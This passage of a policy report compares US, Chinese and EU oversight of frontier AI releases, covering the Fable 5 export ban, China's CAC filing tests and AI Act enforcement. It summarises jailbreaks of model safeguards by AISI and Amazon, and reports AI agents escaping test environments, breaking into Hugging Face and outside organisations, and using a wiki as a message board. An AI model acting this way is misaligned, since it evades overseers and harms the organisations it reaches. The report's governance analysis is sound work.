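| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

### What testers found before the launch

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards to test them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

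AISI's results are public because Anthropic included them in its *System Card* (2026). With the safeguards off, the model was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April. The model took over AISI's simulated network The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. On a newer network with some basic defences, it got no further than step 21 of 23.

AISI also attacked the safeguards on Fable 5. Within a few hours, its red team got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. AISI described these as interim results from a shortened testing period, and its work was unfinished when Anthropic released the model.

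At launch, Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The company considered the remaining risk acceptable, partly because other testers had been much less successful. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts had produced only two successes, both on simpler tasks, although the contestants were attacking similar safeguards on an older model. AISI had gained access in time to find a weakness, but Anthropic released the model anyway.

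Much less is known about the American tests. Anthropic's statement does not name the agency that took part, and the system card's chapter on hacking credits no American government tester. The government has not published its findings. Days before the launch, White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews.

### Amazon's report

The information that prompted the ban came from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws, which the classifiers were meant to prevent. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

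Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, as Fortune (2026) reported. Officials decided on the ban and Trump signed off soon afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

On the public evidence, AISI had already gone further than Amazon. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and reviewed Amazon's report, told the Washington Examiner that Amazon's researchers had tested known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws, and had not uncovered new risks in real software. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

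If Anthropic's tests are right, the ban denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. But a narrow jailbreak can lead to a broader one, as AISI's red team had just shown. Officials acted before anyone had established how far Amazon's method could be extended.

### How an export rule became a recall

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's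 report.

The ban applied inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence even for its own foreign employees. The wording would also have covered the British officials who were testing Fable 5.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, so checking Anthropic's direct customers would not have been enough. The only sure way to comply at once was to turn off both models for everyone, including Americans. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company.

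Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying these grounds to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, as unprecedented.

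It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

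Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the department might answer that access may eventually give away some of the technology, because foreign developers can put enormous numbers of questions to a model and train their own models on the replies, a technique called distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because the rules let a company give a foreign national in the United States the compiled version of an ordinary program without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

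Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which made the suit largely moot.

### Three explanations for the ban

David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the ban by moving to repair the model or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials also resented Anthropic for launching Fable 5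 before the government could set up the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had ordered a week earlier.

Anthropic called the ban a misunderstanding. It said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new frontier releases. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model's safeguards, which supports the second claim.

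However, Anthropic had chosen to rely heavily on those safeguards. It had judged the underlying abilities too dangerous for general release without them. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people can easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose the kind of national security risk that would lead the government to intervene if it came from another technology.

Some outside experts suspected a political motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the ban was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic and the government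 had also quarrelled over access to Mythos. Weeks before the ban, Anthropic showed officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to give access to, then apparently disclosed that about 50 others already had it, according to a Washington Post report cited in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*.

Sacks denied any connection with earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The security explanation is plausible, because Amazon's finding was real and officials soon asked OpenAI to limit a powerful model too. Anthropic, however, received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request. Without the government's technical assessment, outsiders can't tell how much of that difference the danger justified.

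Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the original and later safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may have reached that view only after the ban, but it makes it harder to guess what was in the unpublished evaluation.

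### The terms of release

Lutnick first relaxed the ban on 26 June, when he let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of partner organisations at about 100. He lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

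Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Within days, some users were complaining about blocked coding tasks and basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic made broader promises in public. It said it would give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own staff available to help. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the industry.

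Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities well beyond those of existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, was easy to turn into a weapon, or was easy to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. If officials and the company had already agreed on such a scale by June, they could at least have argued about the same question.

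### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. The concerns behind the request were reportedly similar to those about Fable 5. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". A wider release followed in July.

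The government did not need an export letter this time, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor's two newest models suspended and had good reason to treat the request as more than advice. One person familiar with the Fable 5 ban had already told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in Trump's June order.

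### What a statute would add

The June ban shows that a government without approval powers can still remove a model within a day of hearing about a problem. The removal was complete because both models, unlike open-weight ones, ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled.

Anthropic had no published standard to meet, no hearing and no deadline for the government's decision. On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked about the technical evidence, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the fault, and who would decide on restoring access, by what criteria and on what timetable. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in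 the 2018 act. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said the law did not require one for the kind of letter the department had issued.

Under a statutory approval system, the dispute would have taken place before 9 June, when no customers depended on Fable 5 yet. Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards met a published standard, and the authority would have had to decide whether to wait for AISI to finish. The authority might still have approved the model, but it would have had AISI's findings when it made that decision. Any later jailbreak would have been judged against a standard that both sides already knew.

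A well-designed recall law would require officials to give the company their evidence, hear its reply, state what repair would be enough and let a court review the result. These steps take time, and a jailbreak can spread online in hours, so the law could allow an immediate suspension for serious dangers, provided that a hearing followed within days and the suspension expired unless officials justified it. The law could also limit the suspension to the dangerous functions if the developer could separate them from the rest.

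The Commerce Department has a less arbitrary option under existing export law. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish them in a temporary control category, so that every developer knows the threshold. Anthropic wants Congress to go further. On the day of the ban, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. At the July hearing, Republican congressman Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

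## China's security assessment and filing before public launch

China has had a standing procedure for reviewing AI services before public launch since 2023, whereas the Trump administration had to improvise with export law when it wanted Fable 5 off the market. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), reviews chatbots and image generators before the public can use them. It had accepted more than 1,200 services by the end of October 2026. The reviewers mainly check whether a service gives acceptable answers, especially on politics. They have not published any test of whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon.

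### Registration on paper, permission in practice

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that this category generally covers all public-facing generative AI. Its author, Bit Wise, is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process in 2024.

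Companies, universities and other organisations are exempt if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank can build an assistant for its staff without filing, and a developer can train a model and use it internally.

In practice, the filing is a form of pre-market approval, although the measures do not explicitly require a company to wait for permission. Their filing procedure comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after launch. Scholars therefore disagreed about what the filing was. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who saw it as mere registration, while Matt Sheehan found that officials had turned it into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. By 2026 the Wall Street Journal was stating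 as fact that companies need government approval before releasing most generative AI services in China (Huang and Qu, in *Apple’s AI tools get china approval*).

After launch, the authorities can also warn a company or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

### A chatbot's route to the register

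A Shanghai company that wants to launch a chatbot built on its own model first completes the ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. It then makes a more demanding filing for large models, which includes a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The company also creates test accounts so that officials can try the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC outsources this testing. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The local CAC office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, which quotes a WIRED article. Accounts differ on whether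 every local office runs its own tests or some only pass on the documents.

Once the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepts a chatbot, it adds the chatbot to a public list. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest of its regular notices on filings, requires the company to then show the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page.

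Another company that builds an app on the accepted model only has to register with the local CAC office, so the central CAC doesn't have to review hundreds of similar products. But the app may have weaker filters than the original chatbot or be used for something riskier.

### The test and its pass marks

The company's own assessment follows a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. The last column shows the total of those minimums.

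| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, gender or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, breach of privacy | 140 |
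| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical information | 40 |

The whole bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870. It should update the bank at least once a month.

Testers draw a random sample of at least 1,000 questions and have people judge the answers. They draw another sample of at least 1,000 questions and have software judge the answers using keywords and classifiers. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

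A separate refusal test uses at least 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set draws on a bank that includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything political. The standard also requires a manual check of at least 4,000 items of training data, of which 96% must be acceptable.

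The pass marks apply to the average across all risks, so a chatbot can pass despite doing very badly on one risk. A risk with 50 questions makes up 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank, and a risk with the minimum of 20 questions makes up 4% of a 500-question refusal bank. A chatbot that failed every question about promoting terrorism would therefore probably still pass both tests if its other answers were good. Officials trying the chatbot through their test accounts might notice, but the CAC does not publish what they check.

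After an important update, the company must organise a new safety assessment itself. The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, question how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

### Numbers, delays and penalties

The CAC's list has grown by two-thirds since the end of 2025. The figures below come from Bit Wise, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) and the CAC's notice.

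| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Not given |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Apple waited much longer after first submitting features of Apple Intelligence, its AI system for phones and computers, in early 2025. China paused the review that June, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*, and the CAC accepted the service in July 2026. The 2023 measures set no deadline for a decision, so companies have little protection against such a pause.

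The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government knows how often it turns a service away. A company can hardly fail in a formal sense, because if officials are dissatisfied, it changes the model and tries again, possibly for a long time. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had registered. The rest had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

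More information is public about enforcement after launch. In July 2026 the CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than six times the number of entries on both lists, so many of these products had probably never gone through the filing. Companies also risk prosecution. The bulletin's January issue notes an appeal hearing in the first Chinese case in which a court sentenced AI service providers over obscene content.

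The system has also expanded to new kinds of product. The CAC now announces filings for AI that runs on phones. In September, etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reported filings for services from Honor and Xiaomi, among others. Rules for services that imitate human companionship or conversation took effect in July, and the CAC accepted such a service in September or October.

### Political content and dangerous abilities

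The standard requires at least 400 questions on violations of socialist values. It does not require any that measure a model's skill at hacking, its ability to help with biological weapons or its tendency to escape human control. A question about making a bomb could count under terrorism or harm to health, but the company does not have to include one. If it did, a refusal would show only that the safeguards had worked. The standard's requirements on cyberattacks concern attacks on the AI service itself, such as hidden backdoors and malicious prompts.

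In the previous version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), National Technical Committee 260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. These dangers were not among the 31 risks that companies had to test for, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

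Chinese officials take such dangers seriously outside the filing process. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a safety framework released under the CAC's guidance in 2024 said future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the filing if it includes tests of how agents behave when they can break out of a restricted environment.

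Foreign tests give some idea of what a developer can release under the present system. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which attempted cyberattacks in the July tests despite its safeguards, later escaped from an AISI test environment but did not try to breach other companies' websites. These are not direct tests of a filed product, since the CAC counts services rather than model versions, and Moonshot's Chinese chatbot may have filters that the tested model lacked.

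### Downloads, exports and internal use

The filing requirement applies to services offered to the Chinese public, so publishing a model's weights for download may not trigger it. A company that builds a public chatbot in China on those weights still has to file or register, but somebody who runs a private copy or offers the model abroad does not. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

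The exemption for internal use leaves another gap. A Chinese developer could run a dangerous test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach without filing anything, because the public would not be using the model.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that address dangerous abilities much more directly. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban exports of AI with high success rates at running malicious code, escaping test environments and replicating itself. Frontier models above certain thresholds, such as two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), would need a licence. Companies must register planned exports while the ministries consider the draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

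The planned export controls may do little to restrict open-weight models. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and other open-source exports could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The controls also wouldn't apply to sales within China, so a model barred from export because of its hacking ability could still pass the filing test and be sold there.

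Even as a draft, the proposal may have changed what companies release. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and that Alibaba did not publish the weights of its latest flagship. The companies may also have had their own reasons. Tencent's chief AI scientist warned in November that models would soon be good enough at hacking to do real harm.

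### The research bodies behind the standard

Chinese research bodies influence the filing mainly by helping to write the standard. The 41 organisations that drafted it include Tsinghua and Fudan universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center and the national computer emergency response team. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek also took part, so developers helped write the test that their own products must pass. The CAC does not name the agencies that reportedly test chatbots on its behalf, so it is unclear whether any of the research bodies are among them.

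Other researchers work on the dangers the standard leaves out. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, studies AI safety and governance. Its founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently.

### Approval at scale

China's record weakens the objection that a government could never approve AI products as fast as companies release them. In September and October 2026 the CAC accepted 133 services, more than two a day, whereas AISI had tested just over 30 models in total by April.

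The comparison makes the CAC look better than it should, however, because its test is much easier to run. A company can put 2,000 questions to its own chatbot and use software to judge many of the answers. A cyber range like AISI's Zero Energy takes far more work to build and run. But an authority that tested for dangerous abilities would have far fewer models to examine, since only a few companies build frontier models. It could also copy China's lighter treatment of apps built on a model that has already passed.

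The CAC's test can't stop a danger it doesn't measure. The CAC is almost certain to get access to a public chatbot in China and can respond strongly to what it finds, but it is very unlikely to detect hacking ability if nobody tests for it. It may run unpublished tests for such abilities, but the insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected it to concentrate on content.

A government can also use its approval power for purposes that have little to do with safety. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market for giving frank answers about Chinese politics, without publishing a decision that the company could challenge. A democracy that adopted pre-market approval would need to limit the grounds for refusal by law and let courts review the decisions.

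China could add tests of dangerous abilities to its filing process more easily than Britain or the United States could create an approval system from scratch. But the CAC would need staff who could run the tests, and one lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was already struggling to keep up. The CAC was considering reserving the full process for high-risk models, which could free staff for harder tests. That would help prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons only if the CAC classified models as high-risk based on their dangerous abilities as well as their influence on public opinion.

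## The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, lets companies release any general-purpose model without prior approval, however capable it is, whereas China requires official acceptance before a chatbot can launch. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can use the Act to demand access to a model and, in serious cases, take it off the market. The Act's checks before sale apply to a separate group of products, which it classes as high-risk.

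### High-risk systems

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based on what they are used for. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone products, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps run critical infrastructure. Others are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment before sale. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this itself, checking its documentation and quality management against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, and no official examines the product first. A system that identifies people by their faces needs assessment by an outside body unless its provider has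 followed official technical standards. AI in a medical device goes through the existing procedure for that device, which often involves an outside body. Cars come under separate European law, which requires type approval from a national authority.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI inside regulated products will now start on 2 August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. According to the newsletter AI Central, the rules were delayed because the necessary technical standards were unfinished.

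### What the developer of a large model must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

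The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this figure as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would exceed the threshold:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The same model trained on 8 trillion tokens would fall just below the threshold, at 0.96 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, though it would probably be almost as capable. The Commission can therefore designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model does not belong in that category.

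The developer of the larger model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, reduce the systemic risks it finds, and protect the model against theft.

The Act leaves the details largely to a voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes down in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that limit and reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The code normally calls for independent outside evaluators to take part. But the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it can launch the model without waiting for the AI Office to reply.

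After launch, the developer must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI has sent the AI Office a report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known of the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

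### The AI Office's powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers:

| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers from a provider | Requests to about 30 companies in August, and more to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
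| Evaluation | Test a model, or appoint experts to test it, with access through a programming interface or to source code | No compulsory evaluation announced |
| Corrective measures | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fines | Charge up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None announced |

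The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with turnover above €500 million. Developers can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access, as Cornelißen notes, so they can't withhold a model from the AI Office as freely as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

The European Commission intends to use these powers gradually. Its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice. If those fail, the AI Office can demand information. It can also evaluate the model if the information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Before ordering a model's withdrawal, it would normally hold another dialogue, in which the developer could offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

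### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the second group included more than 30 companies, none of which had published detailed summaries of their training content or joined the informal dialogues.

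The AI Office then turned to the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

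By early December the Commission was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official responded that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the escapes could also show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

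If the Act applies only after an escape, the Commission can punish a company for poor containment but can't inspect the containment beforehand. If developers must also assess the risks of their internal research, the AI Office could ask about a dangerous test before it starts. OpenAI's position may be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased prototype that also took part in the Hugging Face breach, because the GPT-5.6 models had gone to selected partners two weeks earlier. It isn't clear, though, that any of those partners were in the EU.

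### Can the AI Office test a frontier model?

The AI Office can make little use of its right to evaluate models without people qualified to do it. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff in spring 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. By comparison, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and no enforcement work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

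The Commission was also slow to get access to the models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a new model, but the Commission and Anthropic had not yet discussed access after four or five meetings, according to Statement's *Brussels Negotiates AI Access with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA's results and terms of access are not public. Anthropic had already offered ENISA an earlier Mythos model in the spring, so these tests may be more a result of cooperation than of the new powers.

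Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on model testing. Until the AI Office or its contractors publish an evaluation comparable to AISI's, it is hard to judge whether they could find a danger that the developer missed.

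### Between voluntary testing and approval

The Commission can demand access to a model and force its developer to fix problems, which AISI cannot do, so developers have a strong reason to take the Commission's concerns seriously. But it does not approve models before release, as an approval authority would, so it may have to investigate a product that customers are already using.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, before AISI had finished testing its safeguards. If the Commission's powers had applied then, Anthropic would have had to assess the weakness that AISI had already found, but it could still have launched on the same day. The AI Office could have demanded access, run its own tests, held a dialogue and ordered a restriction, but this would have taken much longer than the American export letter. However, Anthropic would have known the legal standard and had a chance to reply before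 a withdrawal.

The Commission can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, so its powers over open-weight models have to work mainly by deterring careless releases. A fine of 3% of turnover may deter a large company with customers in Europe, but it would have less effect on a small foreign developer that gives its model away.

### Do European rules delay new models?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives some idea of how much regulation has delayed European users' access to new models. Its researchers collected 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 and compared their European and American release dates. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

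Overall, 11% of releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in Britain, but the rates varied widely between companies. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU. The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, affected only the web app. Developers in the EU could build on the model through its programming interface as soon as Americans could.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* tentatively attributes 56 of 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation. The 68 cases probably count the EU and Britain separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 67. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where developers had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video seemed to face more difficulty than text models.

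The researchers had to infer companies' motives from public evidence, and a company may prefer to blame regulators for a product that isn't ready. Britain is a useful comparison because its data protection law is similar to the EU's but it had fewer delays. The researchers attribute the gap to stricter EU enforcement and slower guidance. But the EU also has many more languages, and the researchers list language support among the other reasons for late releases. The evidence that regulation caused many delays is fairly good, but the 82% figure is much less certain.

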